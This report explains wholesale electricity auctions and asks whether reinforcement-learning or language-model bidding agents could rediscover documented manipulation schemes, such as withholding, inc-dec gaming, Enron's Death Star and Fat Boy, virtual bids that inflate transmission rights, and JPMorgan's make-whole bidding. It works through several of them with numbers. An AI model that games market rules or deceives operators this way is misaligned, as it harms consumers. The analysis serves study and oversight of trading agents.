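# Could autonomous trading agents rediscover electricity market manipulation strategies?

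## How power markets set prices, and what a bidding agent does in them

Wholesale electricity markets are auctions. Power plants, batteries and traders offer energy, and the grid operator picks the cheapest combination that meets demand. Electricity is hard to store and the wires that carry it have limited capacity, so the auction rules are intricate, and traders have repeatedly found ways to earn money from the rules instead of from supplying power. The worst of this conduct is called market manipulation. It creates a false price or a false signal, or extracts payments by deceiving the market. People devised the schemes on record, but software now calculates many of the offers, and some of it adjusts its own bidding by trial and error with profit as the only goal. According to staff research at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), pricing algorithms are "already a pervasive feature"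 of Australia's main power market and are expected to use more machine learning over time. Whether such software would arrive at the old schemes without anyone suggesting them depends on how the market turns offers into payments, and on what the software can see and do.

### From offers to a price

In an offer, a seller states a quantity of energy and the lowest price it will take, in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). A megawatt-hour is the energy that a thousand one-kilowatt heaters use in an hour. The operator sorts the offers from cheapest to most expensive, forming the supply stack, and accepts them in that order until supply covers demand. The highest accepted offer sets the price that every accepted seller receives, according to the *2024 Energy Primer*, a staff handbook from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most US wholesale power markets. In New York's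 stack, wind farms and dams are at the cheap end and oil-fired plants are at the expensive end.

In practice, an offer lists several prices, each with its own quantity. Australian generators submit ten of these pairs, called price bands. They fix the prices the night before but can shift quantities between bands until almost the moment the operator computes the dispatch. A new price comes out every five minutes.

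Paying everyone the same price gives a small seller good reason to offer at cost. The seller still receives the market price if it settles above the offer. If the seller asks for more than its cost, its plant may stand idle at a price that would have covered its fuel. According to AEMC, this reasoning holds as long as a generator cannot predict its competitors' offers or collude to set them. It is also weaker for large sellers. An owner of several plants may withhold output from one if the higher price earned by the others more than makes up for the lost sales. US operators therefore cap offers at $1,000 per MWh unless the seller can verify higher costs, and no offer above $2,000 can set the price.

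### The same power, sold twice

US operators run the auction in two rounds. The day-ahead market produces a binding financial schedule for each hour of the next day and typically covers about 95 percent of consumption. The real-time market, which runs every five minutes, deals with whatever turned out differently. A plant's revenue is then

day-ahead price × day-ahead quantity + real-time price × (actual output − day-ahead quantity).

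If a plant sells 100 MWh at $30/MWh the day before and then produces only 90 MWh when the real-time price is $50/MWh, it earns $3,000 for the sale and pays $500 for the missing 10 MWh.

That formula also applies to traders who own no power plant. A virtual bid is a financial trade on the difference between the day-ahead and real-time prices. For example, a trader sells 100 MWh day-ahead, delivers nothing, and buys the quantity back at the real-time price. Operators allow this because competition among such traders should pull the two prices together. But virtual bids enter the same clearing calculation as physical ones, so they can affect what others pay. FERC notes that they can set prices and change which plants the operator schedules.

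### Two places, two prices

So far there has been one price everywhere, but prices differ by location when a transmission line reaches its limit, which is called congestion. Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing* shows how in a teaching example with two points on the grid, called nodes, joined by one line.

Node 1 has 100 MWh of demand and a plant with a cost of $20 per MWh. Node 2 has 800 MWh of demand and a plant with a cost of $40 per MWh. Each plant can produce up to 1,000 MWh, and both offer at cost. If the line between the nodes had no limit, plant 1 would serve all the demand. With a limit of 500 MWh, plant 1 covers its own node and sends 500 MWh to node 2, and plant 2 produces the remaining 300 MWh.

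| | No line limit | Limit of 500 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Output of plant 1 | 900 MWh | 600 MWh |
| Output of plant 2 | 0 | 300 MWh |
| Price at node 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Price at node 2 | $20 | $40 |
| Customers pay | $18,000 | $34,000 |
| Plants receive | $18,000 | $24,000 |
| Left with the operator | 0 | $10,000 |

These are locational marginal prices, each of which is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour at that node. Another megawatt-hour at node 1 would come from plant 1 at $20, while another at node 2 could only come from plant 2 at $40. (Real locational prices also include a small charge for energy lost in transmission.) Customers at node 2 pay $40 even for the 500 MWh that cost $20 each to make, and the difference, 500 × $20, is the $10,000 of congestion revenue that stays with the operator.

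That money funds financial transmission rights, which are contracts that pay their holder the price difference between two points of the grid. A right to 100 MWh from node 1 to node 2 would pay $2,000 in this hour, which would protect a supplier that buys at one end and sells at the other. Speculators can buy these rights too, and they gain whenever the line is more congested than the purchase price implied.

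Most of Europe prices electricity by zone. Every plant and customer in a zone, often a whole country, faces one day-ahead price, and the day-ahead auction ignores the limits of the lines inside the zone. If both nodes were in a single zone, plant 1 would sell all 900 MWh at $20, but 800 of those would have to cross a line that carries 500. The operator would therefore have to redispatch after the market closed. Hirth and Schlecht, in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, describe redispatch as raising output downstream of the congestion and lowering it upstream. Here the operator would pay plant 2 $12,000 for 300 MWh, and plant 1 would pay the operator $6,000 to buy back 300 MWh at $20, the fuel cost it saves. The net $6,000 would bring the customers' bill to $24,000, including the $18,000 from the auction. With locational prices they would pay $34,000 and get $10,000 back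 if the operator returned the congestion revenue to them, so the two designs would then cost them the same as long as everyone offered at cost.

Redispatch becomes more expensive when sellers can predict it. A small plant at node 2 with a cost of $15 could sell day-ahead at $20, or hold back and sell to the operator at $40 during redispatch. Holmberg (2025), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, models producers too small to move any price and finds that they can still profit from a predictable price gap between the two stages. All the deregulated US markets have moved to nodal prices, largely for this reason. In Europe, the cost of redispatch and related measures has grown, reaching about €5.2 billion for EU operators in 2022, including €2.8 billion in Germany. How much sellers can exploit redispatch depends partly on how each country pays for it. Austria and Germany reimburse plants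 for their estimated costs, while Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden let the market determine the payment.

Two other kinds of payment matter later in this report. A make-whole payment, which FERC classifies as "uplift", covers the shortfall when a dispatched plant's market revenue is less than its costs as stated in its offer. If the operator needs a plant that offered at $60 while the price is $40, the plant receives the missing $20. Consumers can also be paid for reducing their demand. A factory that normally uses 10 MWh and cuts back to 7 can sell the 3 MWh it did not use. The 10 MWh, known as the baseline, is an estimate, because a meter cannot measure what the factory would have used.

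### Market power, manipulation and tacit collusion

Plant 2 in the example is a pivotal supplier, because 300 MWh of node 2's demand has no other source, whatever plant 1 does. If plant 2 offers at the $1,000 cap instead of $40, the price at node 2 is $1,000 and its profit rises from zero to $288,000 an hour. Plant 1, by contrast, can offer at $39 and earn $11,400, but at $41 plant 2 would undercut it and send power the other way down the line. Plant 2 therefore has market power, the ability to move the price profitably through its own offers. FERC describes the same situation as the typical one, in which a constrained line makes the generation behind it essential. Plant 2 deceives nobody by openly offering at a high price, and using market power is not always unlawful. US operators deal with it through mitigation, the automatic replacement of a suspect offer with a cost-based one. They typically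 test whether the seller could raise the price, whether its offer looks like an attempt to do so, and whether the attempt moved the price.

Manipulation involves something false, such as an overstated forecast. British wind farms behind a congested line are often told to cut their output and are paid for the energy they then don't produce. Holmberg reports a Bloomberg investigation into farms that overstated their expected output and so were paid for withholding power they could not have generated anyway. Bloomberg estimates that this costs consumers about £100 million a year. A wind farm can do this without market power, as long as its counterparty believes the forecast.

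Tacit collusion is different again, because it takes at least two sellers. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) defines it as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate without an explicit agreement to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. AEMC gives the example of petrol retailers in Perth between 2010 and 2015. BP led price increases, the others learned to follow, and margins rose by up to 57 percent. If the retailers had met to agree on the price, they would have been a cartel.

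The two-node market can show why sellers might profit from not undercutting each other. Suppose node 2 has a second $40 plant of the same size. Neither plant is now pivotal, and if the two sellers compete hour by hour, the price falls back to $40. Now suppose that, without communicating, both offer at $80 and split the 300 MWh, for a profit of $6,000 each. Either could undercut by a dollar and make nearly $12,000, but only once if the rival responds by offering at cost from then on. Let γ be the weight a seller puts on the next hour's profit relative to this hour's. Holding the price is worth $6,000/(1 − γ) and undercutting is worth about $12,000, so holding is more profitable when γ exceeds roughly one half.

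Power markets are unusually well suited to collusion. Sellers offer an identical product, demand barely reacts to price, entry is slow and expensive, and the same sellers meet every few minutes. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80 percent of the energy in Australia's national market in 2023. But high profits do not prove collusion, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou stress. Plant 2, for example, could bring the price to $1,000 on its own. A price or profit is called supra-competitive if it is higher than it would be if every seller offered at marginal cost, whatever the cause.

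### Three ways to build a bidder

The oldest kind of automated bidder is an optimizer. It uses a forecast and a mathematical description of the plant or battery to compute the offers with the highest expected profit, and it recomputes them when conditions change. *MARS-DA* (2026), a paper on bidding in day-ahead and real-time markets, criticizes this method for relying on explicit models of uncertainty and repeated optimization.

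The strategies such a program can find depend on how its author modeled the market. Many optimizers treat the price as a given number. If one of these ran plant 2 with a forecast of $40, it would never offer at $1,000, because in its model the offer has no effect on the price. Other optimizers include the market in the model, which economists call bi-level optimization. An outer problem maximizes the plant's profit, and an inner problem reproduces the operator's clearing calculation for each offer the outer one considers. Given the line limit and plant 1's $20 offer, this kind of optimizer will return the $1,000 offer at the first attempt. That hardly counts as a discovery, because the equations already implied the answer.

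A reinforcement learning agent starts with no description of the market and improves by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations, a generator observes its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not its rivals' offers. Its action is a set of offer prices, and its reward is revenue minus cost. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) uses a simpler action, one number between 0 and 1, where 0 means an offer at marginal cost and anything higher is a mark-up. In *Sizing of Battery Considering Renewable Energy Bidding Strategy with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent manages a battery alongside renewable generation. It observes the last period's generation and price and the charge in the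 battery, then chooses a bid and how much to charge or discharge.

Q-learning is the textbook method. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ is the weight on future rewards, as in the example of the two plants at $80. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally picks one at random. This exploration keeps it from settling on the first action that works.

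Suppose plant 2 learns this way, with α at 0.1, γ at 0 and every estimate starting at zero. It tries an offer of $60, earns $6,000 and raises its estimate for that offer to 600. As it repeats the offer, the estimate rises gradually towards 6,000. Then it randomly tries $1,000, the cap. The reward is $288,000, the estimate for that offer rises to 28,800, and the plant offers at the cap from then on. It needs no information about scarcity or pivotal suppliers to do this. A learner that counts only the present hour's reward can find market power because the profit arrives within that hour. Restraint towards a rival raises profit only in later hours, so with γ at 0 the formula contains no incentive for it.

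Q-learning provably finds the best policy in a fixed environment if it tries everything often enough. Real studies lose this guarantee because they replace the table of estimates with neural networks and have many agents learning together, so each agent's environment keeps changing. An agent may also learn poorly. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that rising profits and a flat learning curve do not show that an agent has found the best strategy, and proposes first testing it in a market where the best strategy is known. The test market has one node, 96 intervals in the day, a learner with ten-step offers and a single rival that offers at cost. This check matters most when an agent never finds a scheme, because the scheme may be unprofitable or the training may have been poor.

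The third kind of bidder is a language model. It receives the rules, its costs and the recent results as text, and replies with an offer, often after writing out some reasoning. It has general knowledge from training on a huge body of text, so it can bid sensibly in the first round. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, compared such an agent with random bidding and with a simple trial-and-error learner in a repeated auction among neighbours trading energy. When they moved the agents to an environment different from the one used for learning, the trial-and-error learner's results dropped sharply, but the language model's did not.

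### Rediscovery and recall

That general knowledge makes it hard to tell rediscovery from recall. Rediscovery means that an agent pursuing profit arrives at a scheme that matches a documented one, without being told to use it. Recall means that a language model applies a scheme described in its training data. For example, the energy trader Enron made inc-dec gaming infamous during California's power crisis of 2000–2001, and reports, court records and lecture notes have explained it ever since, so a language model that bids the same way may be drawing on those accounts. Either can happen without a prompt that mentions the scheme, and consumers lose the same money in both cases. But an agent that can work out a scheme from the market's rules might also find schemes that nobody has written down, which recall cannot produce.

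A reinforcement learner trained from scratch has no earlier schemes to recall, so the main question is whether its designer's choices led it to the strategy. If it can only choose a mark-up over cost, it can rediscover economic withholding but not any scheme that needs a second market, because it cannot act there. Evidence of rediscovery would be good if a learner rewarded only for profit, with a wide choice of actions, settled on the documented pattern in run after run. It should also abandon the pattern when the experimenter removes the payment that made it profitable.

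The same test is less useful for a language model, since a model that remembers a scheme may also remember when it is profitable. It suggests recall if the model names the scheme or a famous case in its reasoning, or applies a known trick under rules that make it lose money. The absence of these signs does not prove that the model worked out the scheme itself. Lotfi and colleagues' language-model sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no trader can gain by changing its own bid alone. It was impossible to tell from their bids whether they had reasoned from that particular auction or drawn on general knowledge of auctions.

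*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure, designed for scientific results. Researchers would choose a result and remove from the model everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting steps and indirect routes. After confirming the removal, they would test whether the model can derive the result again from permitted premises, with an outside check on the answer. For a power market, they would have to remove the case records, the academic papers and probably the rule changes that followed each scandal. The model would keep the market's rules and the profit motive, and the market's settlement calculation could check the answer. The paper reports no experiment, and Yang acknowledges that removal is hard because models can rebuild deleted facts through other chains of reasoning and a little retraining can bring them back.

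The alternative is to use a model that was not trained on the material. Researchers have begun to train language models only on text from before a chosen date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for classical Chinese and lists finance models with yearly cutoffs, which are built so that tests on past markets don't draw on knowledge of what happened next. A model whose training text ended in 1995 could not have learned about Enron's trades in California, but it would first need to be checked for later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this by asking about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about something after the cutoff means that later text has slipped in. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that none has, since a model may fail to recall an event that was in its training text. A model limited to old text also has less to learn from than the ones a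 trading firm would use today, so if it failed to find a scheme, a current model might still succeed.

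## Documented schemes and what each one requires of a trader

To tell whether an agent has rediscovered a scheme, an experimenter needs a precise account of what the original traders did. The best-documented schemes come from California, where wholesale prices began to climb in May 2000 and stayed high into 2001. FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) gives the fullest account, drawing on traders' emails, recorded phone calls and bid data.

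In California, the Power Exchange ran the day-ahead auction, while the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ran the grid and a real-time market. The state's three big utilities had to buy all their power through the Exchange. Anyone using the grid had to send CAISO a balanced schedule, with as much generation as consumption. CAISO capped what it would pay at $750 per MWh, then lowered the cap to $500 in July 2000 and $250 in August. Many of the schemes made money from mismatches between the two markets.

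### Withholding

A seller that withholds gives up some sales to earn more on the rest. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 MWh at a cost of $40 per MWh and the price is $50. If it withholds 200 MWh and the price rises to $80, its profit goes from $10,000 to $32,000. The company needs enough capacity to move the price and a way to tell when supply is tight. It doesn't have to wait for the gain, because the higher price applies in the same auction.

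Reliant, which owned power plants in California, physically withheld generating capacity in June 2000. Some of its employees cut the company's day-ahead offers by about 1,000 MW for two days and carried out maintenance that could have waited. Reliant later agreed to pay the California Power Exchange's customers about $13.8 million, FERC's worst-case estimate of the effect on the market.

Economic withholding was more common. A typical inefficient gas plant burned about $56 of fuel per MWh in May 2000 and about $90 in September, because the price of gas had risen. Yet several large generators lowered their offers for the same units from close to $750 in May and June to under $200 in September, following the price cap down. Some also submitted "hockey stick" offers, with a reasonable price for most of a plant's output and an extreme one for the last few megawatts.

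The generators replied that no rule required them to offer at marginal cost. They said pollution permits limited some plants' running hours, so it made sense to save those hours for the highest prices. They also said a high price on the last megawatts covered the risk of a breakdown. FERC's staff answered that none of this explained why offers were highest in May, before the worst of the scarcity. But the staff accepted that supply was short that summer, and recommended investigating only offers above $250.

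It is harder to say how much of the price rise came from withholding. *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) examines a summer when prices were nearly 500 percent above those of the same months in earlier years. It simulates competitive market prices given that summer's gas prices, demand, imports and permit costs. These conditions explained a significant part of the increase but not all of it. According to *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* (Ilias, 2007), Joskow and Kahn attributed the rest to the market power of the five big generators. Borenstein and colleagues used a similar method with confidential data and attributed half of that summer's spending on electricity to market power.

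Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* objects to this kind of comparison because even the most expensive plant has to recover its construction cost, so a price above running cost doesn't prove market power. FERC put the construction cost of a new plant at only $16 to $19 per MWh, while prices often exceeded $500. But FERC's figure assumes a plant that runs 60 percent of the time, and one that runs for a few hours a year would need far more per hour. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt the size of the estimates, but it doesn't explain offers that tracked the cap.

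Duke, the fifth big generator, offered closer to its costs that summer. FERC's staff suggested this was because Duke had already sold much of its output in advance. In the example above, if the company has promised 900 of its 1,000 MWh at a fixed price and then shuts down 200, it has to buy 100 MWh at $80 to keep its promise. The shutdown then loses it $5,000 instead of gaining it $22,000. A bidder's contracts can decide whether withholding is profitable, and an agent whose reward leaves them out will misjudge this.

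Some earlier studies found the generators' behavior consistent with each one withholding on its own. This could be profitable because demand barely reacted to price and there was little spare capacity. Ilias presents evidence that the generators also coordinated. The distinction matters for software because a single bidder can learn to withhold without any response from its rivals.

### Inc-dec gaming

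Withholding takes place within one market, while inc-dec gaming involves two. The trader uses the day-ahead market to create a shortage or surplus at its own location, then profits when the operator has to correct it. *The Role of Demand Flexibility in Addressing Inc-Dec Gaming in Redispatch Markets* (Pozzi, Papadaskalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of this from Britain, Italy and Germany.

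The two-node market shows this if plant 1, at the cheap end of the line, can produce only 700 MWh instead of 1,000. Both nodes belong to one price zone, and the line still carries at most 500 MWh. The day-ahead auction takes 700 MWh from plant 1 at $20 per MWh and 200 MWh from plant 2 at $40, so both plants receive $40 per MWh. Node 1 uses 100 MWh, which leaves 600 MWh for a line that can carry 500. The operator has plant 1 buy back 100 MWh at its fuel cost of $20 per MWh and pays plant 2 $40 per MWh to replace it. This redispatch costs the operator $2,000 net.

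Suppose node 1 also has an old 50 MWh plant with a running cost of $60. It would lose money by producing at a price of $40, but its owner offers the power at $10 and the auction accepts it. Node 1 now has 650 MWh to export, so the operator must remove 150 MWh. In redispatch, the old plant's owner offers to buy back the 50 MWh at $25. The operator accepts this offer first because it is higher than plant 1's $20.

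| | Without the old plant | With the old plant's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus at node 1 beyond the line limit | 100 MWh | 150 MWh |
| Operator pays plant 2 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Operator receives from plant 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Operator receives from the old plant | 0 | $1,250 |
| Net redispatch cost | $2,000 | $2,750 |
| Profit of the old plant | 0 | $750 |

The old plant has sold 50 MWh for $2,000 and bought it back for $1,250 without burning any fuel. Plants 1 and 2 produce what they would have produced anyway, and the operator has lost $750. The scheme also works in reverse at the expensive end of the line, where a plant can hold its power back for redispatch, as the $15 plant described earlier could.

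The owner doesn't need a false document, a partner or a large plant. It needs to predict congestion. If the line turns out to have room, the old plant has to deliver, and running it costs $1,000 more than the sale brought in unless the owner can find cheaper replacement power. At these numbers the scheme pays if the owner is right about the congestion more than 57 percent of the time. The reward comes hours later, in a different market, so an agent trained only on day-ahead profit would never see it. (The next section takes up whether competition would eliminate the profit.)

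### Congestion on paper

In its Load Shift scheme, Enron tried to raise the value of its transmission rights by reporting consumption in the wrong place. It had paid $3.6 million for 1,000 MW of rights on Path 26, a set of lines between northern and southern California, which gave it 62 percent of the rights available from north to south. If Enron reported 100 MW too much consumption in the south and 100 MW too little in the north, CAISO's software would calculate 100 MW of extra flow on the path. Each $1 increase in the hourly congestion price would then earn Enron $1,000 on its rights.

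The rights brought in about $33 million in July and August 2000. According to Electricity Forum, Enron's outside lawyers attributed about $30 million of profit to the scheme in memos, but a later memo called that figure "vastly overstated". FERC's staff agreed with the later memo. Enron could rarely move the congestion price, because offers from two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, usually set it. CAISO had also found that, by understating their own demand, utilities in the north were causing the congestion that made Enron's rights so valuable.

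Enron would therefore have earned most of the money without shifting anything. A learning agent in its place could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the false schedules produced most of its profits. To find out whether the schedules helped, it would have had to compare similar days with and without them.

Death Star was simpler and needed no transmission rights. CAISO paid traders who scheduled power against the direction of congestion, since such flows free up space on the line. Suppose the line from node 1 to node 2 is full and the price difference is $20 per MWh. A trader schedules 50 MWh from node 2 to node 1 and collects $1,000. At the same time, it schedules 50 MWh back to node 2 over someone else's lines for a $150 fee. The two schedules form a circle, so no power flows, but the trader still keeps $850. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials* quotes the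 memo in which the lawyers wrote that Enron got paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion".

The trader has to know where congestion will occur and have access to transmission lines that the operator can't see. Municipal utilities such as Los Angeles's owned such lines. CAISO based its payment on the schedules themselves, so payment followed with little delay.

The sums involved in circular scheduling were small for such a famous scheme. In *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002), CAISO searched for matching imports and exports and found about $2.8 million of Enron revenue that might have come from circular schedules. Only $484,000 of that was on the paths described in the memos. Coral Power, another trading company, earned $3.9 million from matching schedules. But CAISO couldn't tell how many of the matching schedules were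 circular, because the records often didn't show where the power started and ended. Circular schedules could lower other users' congestion charges on paper, but they endangered reliability because operators couldn't rely on the flows.

Two variations required even less of a trader. In one, Enron scheduled an export, collected the congestion payment and then cancelled the export. It made $54,000 this way on three days before CAISO banned the practice on July 21, 2000. In the other, known as wheel-out, a trader scheduled power over a line that was out of service, and CAISO's software paid for the schedule even though it was cancelled.

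The firms that had received wheel-out payments denied planning them. Sempra, a trading company, said that CAISO's notices about lines were unreliable, so it couldn't have known that its schedules would fail. FERC's staff found this hard to believe. Powerex, the trading arm of British Columbia's power utility, said it kept standing offers at the state's borders to relieve congestion, and the software paid on them whenever CAISO took a line out of service without telling Powerex first. If that is true, an ordinary bid was enough to collect the payment, and a program that repeats whatever has paid well could have started using wheel-out by accident.

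### False arbitrage and false schedules

Ordinary arbitrage means buying power where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Three of Enron's schemes resembled this but also relied on something else.

In Fat Boy, a trader overstated its customers' consumption. If it had 600 MWh to sell and customers for only 500, it reported consumption of 600 so that its schedule balanced. The remaining 100 MWh reached the grid without a buyer, and CAISO paid the trader the real-time price for them. According to CAISO, Enron routinely overstated consumption by 500 to 1,000 MW during 2000, roughly doubling the true figure.

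In May 2000, traders adjusted to price changes within days. On May 20 and 21, the real-time price hit the $750 cap, while day-ahead power cost $40 to $50. On May 22, Enron and Powerex scheduled between 1,000 and 2,000 MW of surplus generation for the real-time market. They did it again on May 23, but that day the real-time price fell to around $200 and the day-ahead price rose to between $300 and $500, and they then stopped for a time. A simple learner that compares the two prices each day could learn to do this, provided that it can choose what consumption to report.

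FERC concluded that Fat Boy didn't set the real-time price, because the surplus power was paid whatever price other offers set. CAISO had considered the scheme harmless or even helpful. According to Reliant, CAISO had created an artificial consumption point so that a company without customers could submit a balanced schedule. FERC staff still counted Fat Boy as gaming because it depended on false information.

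The utilities misreported in the opposite direction. For one hour on August 26, 2000, PG&E expected demand of 9,060 MW. It was willing to buy all of that in the day-ahead market only at $75 or less, and half of it at $200. The market cleared at about $249, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW and left the rest to a real-time market designed to supply less than 5 percent of demand. This was withholding by a buyer, and it lowered the day-ahead price of the power PG&E did buy. The staff called this a violation too, but noted that a strategy for reducing costs produces no profits to return.

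Ricochet got around CAISO's price cap, which didn't apply to power that CAISO bought outside its market when it ran short. A trader bought power in the day-ahead auction, sent it to a partner outside the state for a small fee, and sold it back to CAISO the next day as an import. At a purchase price of $150, a $5 fee and a resale price of $250, 100 MWh would earn a profit of $9,500. The trader had to foresee a shortage and hold the power back until CAISO couldn't refuse it.

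Traders defended Ricochet as ordinary arbitrage, in which they took the risk that the real-time price would be lower. FERC's staff replied that raising the price at the last minute on a buyer who can't say no is an exercise of market power. The staff identified ten companies that may have made close to $10 million this way in the first week of December 2000. They also wrote that such purchases typically cost more than the price cap, though CAISO's figures suggest that imports bought outside the market rarely did until late November, when gas prices soared.

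The last of the three, Get Shorty, involved reserves, which are plants that stand ready in case another one fails. A trader sold 100 MW of reserve for an hour at $50 per MW in the day-ahead market and bought the obligation back at $20 in the hour-ahead market, for a gain of $3,000. CAISO's rules allowed this, but Enron's traders sometimes had no plant to put on standby and named one because the form required it. Five companies together made more than $57 million from buying back reserves, including $5 million by Enron. CAISO couldn't tell from the trades alone which of those sales were backed by real plants.

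Two Enron traders, Timothy Belden and Jeffrey Richter, pleaded guilty to federal charges over the schemes. FERC's staff concluded that Enron could not have carried them out alone because it owned too few power plants and transmission lines. An internal handbook told employees which utility to call in each market situation and how to divide the profit, with Enron usually taking half for energy and a quarter for reserves. Secrecy also mattered. In March 2001 an employee warned colleagues not to let Powerex see a new transmission path because Powerex would start using it too. An agent that bids for a single battery has no partners to call or outside transmission lines to use.

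### Losing on one trade to gain on another

Some traders lose money on one trade on purpose because it raises the value of something else they own. For example, a trader may place losing virtual bids that raise the value of its transmission rights.

This example uses the original two-node market, with locational prices and plant 1 at its full 1,000 MWh, but lowers node 2's demand to 480 MWh. The line can carry all of that, so the price is $20 at both nodes and transmission rights are worth nothing. A trader who holds rights to 400 MWh from node 1 to node 2 then places a virtual bid to buy 30 MWh at node 2 in the day-ahead market. The bid raises demand there to 510 MWh, which fills the line. Plant 2 supplies the last 10 MWh, and node 2's price doubles to $40.

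The next day the virtual demand is gone and the price returns to $20. The trader sells the 30 MWh it bought at $40 for $20 each, losing $600. US operators settle transmission rights on day-ahead prices, so the rights pay 400 × $20, or $8,000. The trader's net gain is $7,400, and customers at node 2 have paid an extra $9,600 for their day-ahead power. The scheme is profitable whenever the trader holds rights to more than the 30 MWh it sells at a loss.

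Ledgerwood (2012) presents a model of this kind in *Using Virtual Bids to Manipulate the Value of Financial Transmission Rights* and writes that it mirrors the reasoning in that year's Constellation settlement. Constellation, a large energy company, agreed to give up $110 million to three grid operators in the eastern United States and pay a $135 million penalty.

Some financial traders in the Midwest may also have accepted losses in the power market to raise the value of transmission rights. In *Limits to arbitrage in electricity markets*, Birge, Hortacsu and colleagues (2018) studied the financial crisis and a period of high trading charges, both of which changed the amount of speculation for reasons outside the power market. They found that speculators did little to narrow the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. Some speculators bet in the wrong direction and took large losses,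 which Birge and colleagues found consistent with an effort to raise the value of transmission rights. This is weaker evidence than a confession, since traders can also lose money through bad judgment or while hedging, but large losses from betting against a visible price gap still need an explanation.

The linked position can also be a contract tied to a published price index. FERC's staff describe a BP trader who, in April 2000, held power for October delivery at Palo Verde, a trading hub in Arizona. He offered power on an electronic platform at $44.15, slightly above the last high, and asked a Reliant trader to accept. He then privately bought the power back at the same price. The platform recorded a new high, and his existing holdings rose in value on BP's books. This version cost nothing, but it required a partner willing to make a sham trade.

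A trader without a partner can try to raise the index by buying at a real loss. Suppose the trader holds a 1,000 MWh contract that gains $1 per MWh for each dollar the index rises. The trader buys 100 MWh at $3 above the going price and loses $300. If those purchases raise the index by a dollar, the contract gains $1,000.

FERC accused Barclays, the British bank, of this kind of trading in and around California. Troutman's *JPMorgan Settles FERC Manipulation Allegations for $410 Million* (2013) dates the conduct to 2006–2008. In July 2013 FERC assessed $453 million in penalties and $34.9 million in repaid profits against the bank and four of its traders, according to Husch Blackwell's *Another Shoe Drops as FERC Settles J.P. Morgan Investigation*. These sums were not a final judgment. Barclays contested the charge and, according to King & Spalding, chose a procedure that lets a federal court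 review the facts and the law afresh and then reduce or cancel the penalty.

Whether a software agent would discover this scheme depends mainly on which profits its reward includes. An agent rewarded only for its virtual trades would stop making the bid after a few attempts, because each one would lose $600. If its reward also included profits from the transmission rights, the same bid would show a gain of $7,400, and the agent could learn to repeat it without any concept of a linked position. The discovery would be much less likely if the firm ran a separate program for each kind of trade.

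### Bids built to collect make-whole payments

JPMorgan's power-trading unit had the rights to sell the output of several old gas plants in Southern California, which cost more to run than the market usually paid. Two of them, at Huntington Beach, lost money from January to August 2010. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes what the traders changed that September.

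A gas plant can't run below a certain minimum output, so its owner offers that first block of energy as a package. The rules allowed a package price of up to twice the estimated cost. JPMorgan offered one plant's first 91 MWh at $8,199, or about $90 per MWh, when the cost was about $45 and market prices were $30 to $35. It offered everything above the minimum at minus $30, so it would pay CAISO to take that power. The average of the two offers was low enough for the day-ahead software to schedule the plant.

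The next day JPMorgan set its real-time offers slightly above the market price. CAISO's software then selected cheaper power elsewhere and dispatched the plant down to its minimum output, so JPMorgan never produced most of the power it had offered at a loss. This reduction also set one factor in the make-whole formula to zero, and CAISO paid the full $90 on top of the market revenue for the same energy. A much higher real-time offer would have made the reduction more certain but could have lowered the payment.

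On September 22, 2010, one Huntington Beach unit took in $71,962 from the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other operating costs. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this loss into a profit of $125,382. Over about half a year, the two plants lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5 to $2 billion through 2018 if the company used the strategy at all of its California plants.

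CAISO blocked the strategy with a rule change, and JPMorgan tried others. FERC's investigators counted twelve strategies in all, ten of which began while the investigation was under way. In one, the traders offered power at minus $30 for the last hours of a day, then asked $999 for the two hours after midnight. CAISO's software evaluated each day separately and took into account that a plant can't stop instantly, so CAISO paid $999 for power worth about $12 while the plant slowed down.

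Some of JPMorgan's attempts failed. In February 2011 its traders alternated between low and high prices every other hour in the Midwest, hoping to collect payments as the plants raised and lowered their output. The grid operator's software didn't make those payments, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day. In another Midwestern scheme, the traders secured a four-hour commitment at a low price, then raised the plant's minimum running time to 20 hours and its energy price to $1,000. The company would have collected about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if an operator had not intervened manually.

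JPMorgan agreed to a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. FERC's investigators argued that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. Apart from the false running time, though, the rules allowed a seller to submit the numbers in those bids.

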